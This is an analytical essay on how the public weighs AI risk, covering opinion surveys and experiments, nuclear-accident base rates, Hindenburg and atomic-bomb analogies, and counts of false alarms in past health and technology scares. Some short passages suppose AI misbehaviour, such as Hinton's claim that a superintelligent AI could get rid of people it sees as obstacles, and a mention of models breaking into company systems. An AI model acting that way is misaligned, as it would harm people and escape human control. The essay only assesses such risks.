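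Shorter messages seem to change opinions less. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues showed people a single sentence, with an image, before asking whether they supported the development of AI. Support was 58 percent among people who saw no message, 59 percent among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55 percent among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity". One sentence about extinction had less effect than 400 words about surveillance and lost writing skills, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether length was the reason.

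In the dissertation experiment, all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. How afraid people felt and how effective they expected regulation to be both predicted support. This may explain why the hopeful article, which described promising ways to reduce the risk, did at least as well as the frightening one. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a smaller pilot, with 100 participants, in which short explanations of AI risk raised both concern and support for regulation. A sample that small can give only a rough idea of the size of an effect, and Wilson wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

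*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered fifteen questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The study scored each message by how often people picked it as the most or least compelling.

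Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The experiment can rank messages, but it can't show whether any of them changes minds, because it had no comparison group that answered without seeing them. The lowest-ranked message may still raise support for regulation, and the highest-ranked may only remind people of a worry they already have.

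Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy organisations and want to mobilise the public, argue that stories of present-day harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, can make AI a more prominent political issue "regardless of how common they may be". They attribute this to the availability heuristic, so they are in effect recommending deliberately using a mental shortcut that leads people to misjudge frequency. This may be good advice for a campaign, since a rare harm can still deserve attention, but such a story is weak evidence in an argument about probability.

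Their results also suggest that vivid stories don't always work. One mental health message told a short personal story about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. The message did badly enough to lower the average for the whole theme. They conclude that the subject of a message matters more than how it is told.

They had to explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After* helped change American opinion on nuclear weapons, although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They argue that viewers could connect the film to something real because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the firebombing of other cities were still within living memory. If they are right, warnings about AI catastrophe have no comparable memory to draw on, and campaigners may be tempted to invoke other disasters instead.

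### What people bring with them

An article or talk changes opinions people already hold, and those opinions differ a good deal between groups. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the dangers as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The gap was larger for impact (a coefficient of 0.65 in the researchers' statistical model) than for likelihood (0.31). Voters also wanted AI development to go more slowly.

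Experts and voters both thought existential dangers less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. So if people in a poll are less concerned about extinction than about job losses, they don't necessarily consider extinction less important. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts are complacent, perhaps because they have an interest in playing down risks they help create, or whether voters are alarmed by emotive subjects such as terrorism. The experts may also be unrepresentative, since only 120 of the roughly 8,000 emailed agreed to take part.

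Experts sometimes give higher probabilities than the public. When another team asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible effects of AI, both benefits and harms, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely overall and the risks as lower. How the public compares with experts therefore depends heavily on which outcomes a survey includes.

Some people expect the world to end whatever happens with AI. In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports on Matthew Billet and colleagues' survey of 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. They asked how severe the risk was and whether the participant would support extreme measures against it, such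 as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risks as more severe. People who expected a divine power to bring it about were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns held when the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism and general belief in conspiracies. But the survey is correlational, and the findings Petrova describes cover all five kinds of risk together, so the link for AI alone could be stronger or weaker. Still, the findings suggest that someone who expects humans to destroy the world may take a precedent like Chernobyl as confirmation, while someone who expects a divine plan may see less reason to act on it.

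Polls of the general public show mixed feelings. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), posted in July, 45.4 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9 percent at least somewhat agreed that it would make life worse. But 69.5 percent expected unintended harmful outcomes and 51.7 percent expected unintended valuable ones, so many people must have expected both.

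A single poll can't show whether the hacking incidents of summer 2026 changed anyone's mind. A pollster would have to ask comparable samples the same questions before and after the incidents became public, and other news from the same months could still explain a change. A stronger design would compare people who had heard of the incidents with similar people who had not. It would ask separately how worried they are about AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and which policies they support, since a dramatic incident could raise worry without affecting the other two answers.

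### Testing a precedent against a base rate

None of these experiments compares a famous disaster with a base rate. The experiment with the single-victim stories comes closest, because half of its stories contained statistics, but those statistics described the scale of a harm, not how often new technologies lead to disaster. Research on COVID-19 offers a possible model. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues studied emotional anecdotes alongside charts and interactive simulations as ways of telling people about the risk. They warn that people who know little about a risk may distrust accurate data if it surprises them. An experiment on AI would therefore need to measure whether participants believed the base rate, as well as whether they used it.

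An experiment could test the effects of vivid precedents and base rates by giving four groups the same neutral description of AI. One group would then read a short comparison of AI to Chernobyl, and another a short comparison of fear of AI to the bans on coffee. The other two groups would read the same comparisons followed by a base rate, such as the number of technologies on a fixed list that later caused a disaster of a stated size. Everyone would then estimate the percentage chance of AI catastrophe by a certain date and, separately, of extinction, rate their worry, and give their view of a specific policy, such as requiring a licence to train the most powerful models.

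Without a base rate, people who read about Chernobyl would probably estimate a higher chance of AI catastrophe than people who read about coffee. If people rely on such examples only because they have nothing better, the gap should shrink once both groups know the base rate. If the gap stays the same, people are neglecting the base rate, and publishing better statistics would do little to improve the public argument.

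This experiment would need many participants. If the Chernobyl and coffee comparisons lead to average estimates that differ by *d* standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, that is about 390 people per group. Testing whether the base rate removes the gap takes twice as many, about 780 per group, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. If the base rate only halves the gap, detecting the change takes about 3,100 per group, or 12,500 people in all, which is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together.

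Nobody knows the true probability of AI catastrophe, so researchers also can't mark anyone's estimate as wrong. They could instead test whether people take into account how an example was chosen. Half of the coffee readers would learn that a sceptic had picked coffee from a list of twenty past alarms, and the other half that a computer had drawn it at random from the same list. The hand-picked false alarm should barely change anyone's estimate, while the random one should lower it slightly. If both halves lowered their estimates by the same amount, they would be ignoring how the example was chosen, which would be a mistake whatever the real risk from AI. The researchers could run the same test on readers of the Chernobyl comparison, using a list of past technologies of which some caused disasters and others did not.

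## Disasters cited as warnings about AI

People who warn about AI often cite three disasters: the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, the 1937 burning of the airship Hindenburg, and the 1945 atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They use them to make quite different claims, few of which are about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Four claims about Chernobyl

In April 1986 a badly designed experiment at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, caused an explosion and a fire that destroyed a reactor and spread radioactive material over much of the northern hemisphere. According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, the explosion killed two workers, radiation sickness killed 28 more, and the fallout caused about 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer. Estimates of total premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands, according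 to the American security think tank CNAS (2023).

Commentators don't agree on what would count as an AI Chernobyl. Hinton expects an attack on the power supply. The Spectator lists several contenders, starting with a market meltdown, and Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* considers disasters in cybersecurity, infrastructure and biotechnology. Even people who picture the same event may be making any of four claims:

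- An accident like Chernobyl will happen with AI.
- Weak safety culture will cause it.
- It will wake governments up.
- It will destroy public trust in the AI industry.

Hinton predicted an accident in November 2026, saying the world would see "Chernobyl" that year or the next. He added that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention", Landymore reports, and explained that he meant world leaders other than Donald Trump. A year earlier he had said only that humanity may need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the dangers of AI, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025), which doesn't imply that one will happen.

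Stuart Russell told an Indian AI summit that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). Other company heads fear such a disaster and expect it to turn the public against AI, according to reporting by *The Economist* cited in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Both views could be right, since a disaster would probably bring new regulation and a loss of trust together.

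The claim about safety culture concerns how accidents happen, so a single accident can be good evidence for it. The CNAS essay brings up Chernobyl while arguing that Beijing's haste has invited disaster before and could do so again with AI. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* makes a similar point about companies: if one of them deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission to do the same. Bhardwaj also treats the nuclear industry as a model, arguing that AI companies should learn from how it regulated itself. People can check whether AI companies make similar mistakes by looking at how they test and release their models.

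Only the claim that an accident will happen is a forecast of harm, and it is not a forecast of extinction. Even if Chernobyl's eventual toll were 80,000, at the high end of the estimates, that would be a ten-thousandth of the roughly 800 million deaths that the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament required for a catastrophe. Hinton also has different reasons for fearing extinction and expecting a blackout. He told Kennedy that a super-intelligent AI could get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle, whereas people with bad intentions could cause a blackout using AI no more capable than today's. If a blackout led governments to impose strict controls, it might even make extinction less likely.

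### From accidents to a rate

Forecasting harm requires a rate, and nuclear power is a good example for learning to calculate one because the denominator, total operating experience, is well known. Engineers measure it in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor running for one year. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* puts the total for commercial nuclear power at over 20,000 reactor-years.

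Three well-known accidents destroyed five nuclear power reactors. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted, but the building contained most of the radiation. The 1986 Chernobyl accident destroyed one reactor. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling, and the cores of three reactors melted.

Counting five reactors in 20,000 reactor-years gives a rate of 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, while counting three accidents gives about 1 in 6,700. Other ways of counting give other rates. The last column of the table assumes that the world continues to add 450 reactor-years every year.

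| What one counts | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Average gap between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents (Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 22 years |
| Those two and Three Mile Island | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 15 years |
| Power reactors destroyed in the three accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 9 years |
| All events with core damage, including some at research reactors | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 4 years |

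The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, refers to two "major" accidents and to three "significant" ones on the same page. The count of five destroyed reactors is also open to argument, because the owners wrote off a fourth reactor at Fukushima after a hydrogen explosion and never restarted Greifswald 5 in East Germany after a partial core melt in 1989. Including both makes seven, or about 1 in 2,900. The figure of ten comes from Visualizing Energy, which warns that it overstates today's risk because most of the events happened in the industry's early years. The rate should also include accidents at research reactors only if it includes those reactors' running time.

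Whether to count reactors or accidents depends on the question. An insurer who covers a single reactor wants to know the chance of losing it, so every destroyed reactor counts. Someone estimating how often nuclear accidents will happen worldwide should count the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident, because one tsunami caused them all. Rose and Sweeting discuss whether accidents at the same site are statistically independent in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*.

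The choice affects whether the record contradicts the engineers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a calculated rate of core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. At exactly that rate, one would expect two events in 20,000 reactor-years. If events are independent, the chance of seeing three or more is 32 percent, so three accidents would be unremarkable. The chance of seeing five or more is only 5 percent, so a person who counts reactors may conclude that the engineers were too optimistic. (The test isn't a clean one, because Chernobyl's designers didn't have to meet the American standard.)

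With so few accidents, chance affects the estimated rate even more than the method of counting does. If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years runs from about one per 32,000 reactor-years to one per 2,300.

*Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) in effect compares an inside view with an outside view. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and the chance that the containment would then fail at 1 in 100, which together give 1 in a million. By 2011, four reactors had suffered a meltdown with a major release of radiation, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. That is a rate of 1 in 3,625, about 275 times the engineers' figure.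 Lelieveld and his colleagues rounded it down to 1 in 5,000 because a rate calculated just after a disaster is biased upwards. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives 1 in 7,250, still about 140 times the engineers' figure, so their estimate looks much too low either way.

Russell also compares the rates of risk from AI and nuclear power. According to a column in The New World, he says that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, but that some heads of AI companies put the risk closer to 1 in 10, which is 10 million times too high. This is a better argument than a story about Chernobyl because it compares a risk with a standard. But one in a million is the standard that European regulators set for new reactors, and existing reactors have melted down at more than a hundred times that rate, while the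 1 in 10 figure is the opinion of a few executives and isn't based on any record of past events.

The average over seventy years may also be a poor guide to the next ten. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that accidents costing more than $20 million became significantly rarer after Chernobyl, falling to between 2 and 3 a year for every 1,000 reactors. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, and found that the industry had learned little or nothing from its accidents, depending on which list they used. They had to use lists from *The Guardian* and from Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has no public one, according to Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*

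Forecasts of the worst accidents are even less stable. In 2015 Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated a 50 percent chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by the same team, used 216 events instead of 174 and lengthened the period to between 60 and 150 years. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the cost of all the accidents in the earlier dataset, so the forecasts depend heavily on one event.

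### Why AI has no reactor-year

The reactor-year is a good unit because regulators license every power reactor, nobody can run one secretly for long, and a year of running one reactor is roughly like a year of running another. No unit for AI has these properties, whether an analyst counts the companies that build the most powerful models, the models themselves, the requests they answer, or the hours that AI agents work unsupervised.

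Suppose an AI accident kills a thousand people in 2027, after ten companies have spent five years building the most powerful models and those models have answered a trillion requests. That is one accident in 50 company-years, or one in a trillion requests. Both rates describe the past correctly, but they give different forecasts. If the same companies carry on for another five years and their models answer ten trillion requests, the rate per company-year predicts one more accident and the rate per request predicts ten.

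The risk per unit may also change quickly. A chatbot from 2020 could write a misleading paragraph, while some models from 2026 have broken into companies' computer systems. A year of running the older model is weak evidence about the risk of running the newer one for a year, even if someone has carefully counted both.

The numerator of the base rate, the number of AI accidents, is also hard to establish because the two best-known lists define incidents differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out both definitions. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor calls something an incident only if it led to harm, and puts events that could plausibly have done so in a separate category of hazards. If an AI system almost blacked out a city, the event would therefore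 be an incident on the first list and a hazard on the second. Both lists depend on news reports, so they miss unreported accidents and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports of such databases.

It can also be unclear whether AI was involved. Tangermann reports that after an American strike hit an Iranian school in 2026 and killed more than 160 people, the military refused to say whether it had used AI to plan the attack. An analyst would have to decide whether to count those deaths without knowing if AI was used.

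### The Hindenburg and public trust

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told *The Guardian* in February 2026 that "the Hindenburg disaster destroyed global interest in airships" and that a similar moment was "a real risk for AI". That month he gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), "This is not the AI we were promised". According to RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, his examples of possible AI disasters include a lethal software update for driverless cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He predicts that something of this kind will happen because companies are rushing their products to market.

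Wooldridge thus makes three of the four claims. He forecasts an accident, blames it on commercial pressure, and expects it to damage trust. The Hindenburg, a German airship, caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died. It is evidence mainly for the claim about trust.

The Hindenburg is a somewhat odd example, because it wasn't the deadliest airship accident. The American airship Akron crashed into the Atlantic in 1933 and killed 73 people. Britain had already abandoned its airships after the R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48. But newsreel cameras filmed the Hindenburg burning, and people still remember it. Airships might have disappeared within a few years anyway, because Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane in 1939.

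Nuclear power better supports the claim about trust. Just Security reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, and nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. It cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl than before. These are associations, and countries may also have stopped building because reactors were expensive or demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Nuclear power also remained in use, with 449 working reactors worldwide at the end of 2021.

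Aviation is a counterexample. Aeroplanes crash every year, investigators study each crash, and people keep flying. This may be because travellers could replace airships with aeroplanes, and governments could replace reactors with coal and gas, but aeroplanes have no good replacement on long journeys. If so, the effect of an AI disaster would depend on how easily people could do without the product that failed. After a fatal software update, they might give up driverless cars but keep using chatbots. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while airships were never part of everyday life for more than a few people.

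### The atomic bomb and government control

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell and others increasingly apply Cold War thinking to AI, with the United States and China racing as the United States and the Soviet Union once did. Hinton said in 2025 that AI isn't like nuclear weapons, "which are only good for bad things".

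The atomic bomb differs from Chernobyl as a precedent because its makers intended the destruction. It shows that a new technology can give governments the power to kill on an enormous scale and that rivals may race to build it despite knowing the danger, but not that a system will escape its makers' control.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that both technologies can be used for peaceful or military ends, emerged during a rivalry between great powers, and need scarce physical inputs (uranium or plutonium for the bomb, advanced chips for AI). They think the differences matter more. Making a bomb requires steps that have no peaceful purpose, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. The same AI system can help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Governments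 controlled the bomb from the start, but in 2023 they built only two notable AI models, while firms built 51.

AI has not yet caused mass deaths, whereas by the end of 1945 nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did to a city. So the better comparison with AI today may be the years from 1938 to 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and disagreed about what to do. The physicists turned out to be right, but people remember them partly for that reason, and a precedent chosen because it came true is weak evidence about warnings in general.

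The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* raises a different objection to the comparison. It argues that signatories of the 2023 statement invite people to imagine AI as a sudden blow, like a nuclear strike. The essay prefers the comparison with nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, because AI may do its damage through slow and uncertain disruptions to systems that people rely on. On that view, governments waiting for a disaster like Hiroshima might miss the harm entirely.

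The bomb is nevertheless the best test of the claim that disasters wake governments up. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear governance responded to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how governments between 1944 and 1951 seriously discussed ideas that would normally have looked naive. One was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to give an international body control of the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other. Hiroshima did wake governments up, but they still spent the next two decades building thousands of bombs.

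### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics often say the two technologies are too different for such lessons to apply. Hatz replies that many of the lessons don't depend on the technologies being alike.

One use of the comparison with nuclear weapons is to borrow concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted the idea to AI. In their version, countries would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the infrastructure they needed. The nuclear theory doesn't settle whether this would work, but it helps people state exactly what would have to be true, for example that each side could find and damage the other's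 data centres.

The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and found that Soviet spies obtained its key ideas despite extraordinary security. An AI company might plan to leave most of its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, trusting secrecy to give it a long enough lead. Ord's finding is a reason to doubt that plan, because even security as strict as the Manhattan Project's would probably leave rivals close behind.

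Several researchers and politicians have proposed an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Hatz reports that most analyses of this idea stress its limits, for example that inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software. Some researchers therefore propose tracking AI chips instead. Others borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, where a developer must show that risks are below a set threshold before going ahead.

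These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they all concern mechanisms and institutions, and none helps estimate how often a new technology causes a catastrophe. Hatz's conclusion that the comparison is clearly useful to scholars should also be discounted somewhat, because the review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI. It would have left out researchers who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend.

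Hatz also reports that several of the reviewed authors raise the problem of having only a single case. There was no second Cold War in which the United States kept fewer secrets or offered the Soviet Union better terms, so nobody can tell which of several plausible causes made the Baruch Plan fail. This problem is much worse for the bomb than for reactors. Researchers can study how regulators prevent meltdowns by comparing hundreds of reactors in 36 countries, but the nuclear age offers only one large example for studying whether rival powers can agree to give up a new source of power.

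Klyman and Piliero suggest adding the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrains how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behave near one another, and the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. But both agreements came out of the same rivalry as the bomb, so they are hardly independent of it, just as the three reactors at Fukushima were hardly independent of one another.

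## False alarms cited as reassurance about AI

Some people answer warnings about AI with a list of earlier warnings that came to nothing. Rational Optimist Society's *The only AI fear to take seriously* compares the panic over AI to scares about the Walkman, coffee and chess. Its guest, Louis Anslow, runs the Pessimists Archive, which collects such scares. According to Freethink's *Louis Anslow*, the project aims to "jog our collective memories" about the hysteria that new technologies often provoke. Anslow has also written about an old campaign against manufactured ice and an American attempt to ban fake photographs in 1912.

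A list like this supports only the weak argument that because some alarms were false, this one probably is too. A stronger argument is that predictions of doom have such a poor record that a new one deserves a low prior. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) comes close to making it. The editorial responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, who had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Its writers say they would be concerned if they hadn't heard countless predictions of this kind. They cite Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next decade, and Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s.

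Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, used both arguments in a 2023 essay on the firm's website. He wrote that "every new technology that matters" has sparked a moral panic, cited the Pessimists Archive, and compared people who fear AI to an apocalypse cult. He also conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

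Andreessen's premise undermines the weak argument more than he seems to notice. If every important technology causes a panic, then dangerous and safe technologies cause panics equally often. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a panic over AI is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who accepts the premise should ignore the panic and ask how often important technologies cause disasters, which they can't learn from a collection of panics.

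Andreessen dismisses the risk of extinction mainly on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". This is an inside-view argument, based on what AI is rather than on history, so it doesn't depend on the coffee story.

### Repairing the coffee argument

In his 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looks for a principle that the coffee story could illustrate and considers two. The first is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. The second is that the world never ends, so prophecies of doom have a terrible record. But the people who warned of overpopulation and cooling predicted that many would die, not everyone, and nobody thought coffee would end the world. Without a principle, he says, one might as well argue that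 AI is a kind of fish because someone once wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish.

Alexander adds that prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that a sceptical acquaintance would say nobody predicted these long enough in advance. Another reader argued that big disasters usually arrive unpredicted, so a prediction of doom should make people less worried. The second reader confuses how often warnings prove right with how often disasters come with a warning. For example, a smoke alarm may detect every fire even if burnt toast causes nine in ten of its alarms.

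Many of Alexander's counterexamples concern the second rate. He lists OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions before the First World War as dangers that people took too lightly. These cases don't show how often warnings are right. Leaded petrol is a better example for his purpose, because people did warn about it. According to *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), someone called for a ban in Britain in 1928, and Australia finished phasing out leaded petrol only in 2002.

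Another reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a better way to repair the argument, which is to claim only that most threats don't come true when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. This is a sensible rule for dealing with salesmen, and it would explain why Andreessen claims that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". But the rule also applies to reassurance, and Andreessen's firm stands to gain if governments leave AI alone. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point to leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to deny that their products were dangerous, whether or not they were.

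### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's story about Ernest Rutherford, like the coffee story, is only a curiosity without a count of similar cases, which nobody has made. The count would have to show that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong. Rutherford was wrong about nuclear chain reactions, and others were wrong about heavier-than-air flight, but as Alexander points out, the people who called perpetual motion impossible were right.

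The Rutherford story is more useful against Andreessen, who comes close to claiming certainty when he calls the idea of an AI deciding to kill people a "profound category error". Rutherford knew more about the atom than almost anyone of his time and was still mistaken. His mistake is a good reason for Andreessen to be less sure, but it gives no reason to think Andreessen is wrong.

People who worry about AI sometimes object to arguments from history and then make one themselves. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that using the past to predict a safe future for AI "stands on shaky ground". They also argue that sceptics shouldn't call things impossible, because much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. If the past is a poor guide to AI, that weakens this argument too.

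### Which fear of coffee was false?

People have feared coffee for several reasons, and not all the fears were baseless. HumanProgress' *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 9 Coffee* recounts two English scares of the 1670s. Women complained in a petition that coffee was ruining their husbands as lovers. The next year, Charles II announced a ban on coffee houses, partly because tradesmen were wasting time there. In the twentieth century, people feared that coffee caused pancreatic cancer.

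Other rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution. Alexander notes that they had a point, because people who met in coffee houses helped to organise the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the French Revolution. One could reply that both revolutions would have happened without coffee. Still, the coffee scare, the most famous false alarm in the argument over AI, may have been partly right, and whether it counts as false depends on which fear one considers.

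### Counting warnings fairly

A fair test of the strong argument needs a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. For each warning, researchers would record who gave it, how much harm they expected, by when and how likely they thought that harm was, and whether anyone acted on the warning. Judges with different views about AI would then decide what had happened.

Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset of past predictions of technological doom. In *marcel2's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marcel2 describes asking several people in AI safety for one and not finding any. The post suggests recording whether several people working on a technology thought it could be very bad for society. That would help distinguish technologies like the atomic bomb from ones like the Walkman.

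The closest thing to a fair count of true and false alarms concerns health scares. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a list of public controversies over technology. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, later judged 31 of these cases, from 1948 to 1971, using about thirty more years of research. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That is 58 percent valid, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval is about 41 to 74 percent.

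Lawless chose the cases before many of the outcomes were known, so his list is less likely to favour either side than one compiled by a campaigner. But it includes only warnings that became controversies, which leaves out any that everyone accepted at once or that nobody noticed.

Mazur also found that valid warnings were more likely than false ones to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from government officials or campaigners, and to appear when the news wasn't already full of other health threats. The amount of hype made no difference, so the hype that irritates sceptics is not evidence against the warnings about AI. The other signs are mixed for AI. Eminent scientists such as Hinton and Russell are among those giving the warnings, but many of the warnings are personal judgments rather than research findings, and they arrive amid much other alarming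 news.

### Four false alarms out of 88

The best-known count of false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume, in 2001, covered warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. To find some, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They then checked each against reviews by scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization.

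They had a strict definition of a false alarm, or "regulatory false positive". A regulator had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show, with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent), that the risk wasn't real. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
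| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered too few of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu in 1976. The figure of four is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean that only four of the 88 fears were baseless. The claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer isn't counted as a false alarm, because no regulator acted on it. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which large studies have refuted, isn't counted either.

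If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, then 15 of the 43 cases with a clear answer were false, or 35 percent. If the 32 uncertain cases were also false, the share would be 47 of 75, or 63 percent. Both figures are too high, partly because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. But the popular summary gives too low a figure. PreventionWeb cites the finding of "only four clear cases" as evidence that precaution is nearly always beneficial, which doesn't follow when regulators took no action in eleven of the cases and 32 remain uncertain.

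The bigger problem is that most of the cases came from a few authors who think governments regulate too much. The study therefore shows how often these critics were right to call a warning false, not how often warnings in general are false. If the critics chose with any skill, false alarms should be more common on their lists than among all warnings, so the small number that hold up is still evidence against the critics. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. But the agency had picked its ignored warnings as instructive examples, so the two groups don't come from a common list.

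The study is also limited as evidence about AI. Nearly all of its cases are foods, drugs, chemicals and other hazards that harm some of the people exposed to them, and researchers can compare exposed people with unexposed people. None is a warning that a new technology could take control from humans or kill everyone. The 58 percent of warnings that were valid on Mazur's list is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction.

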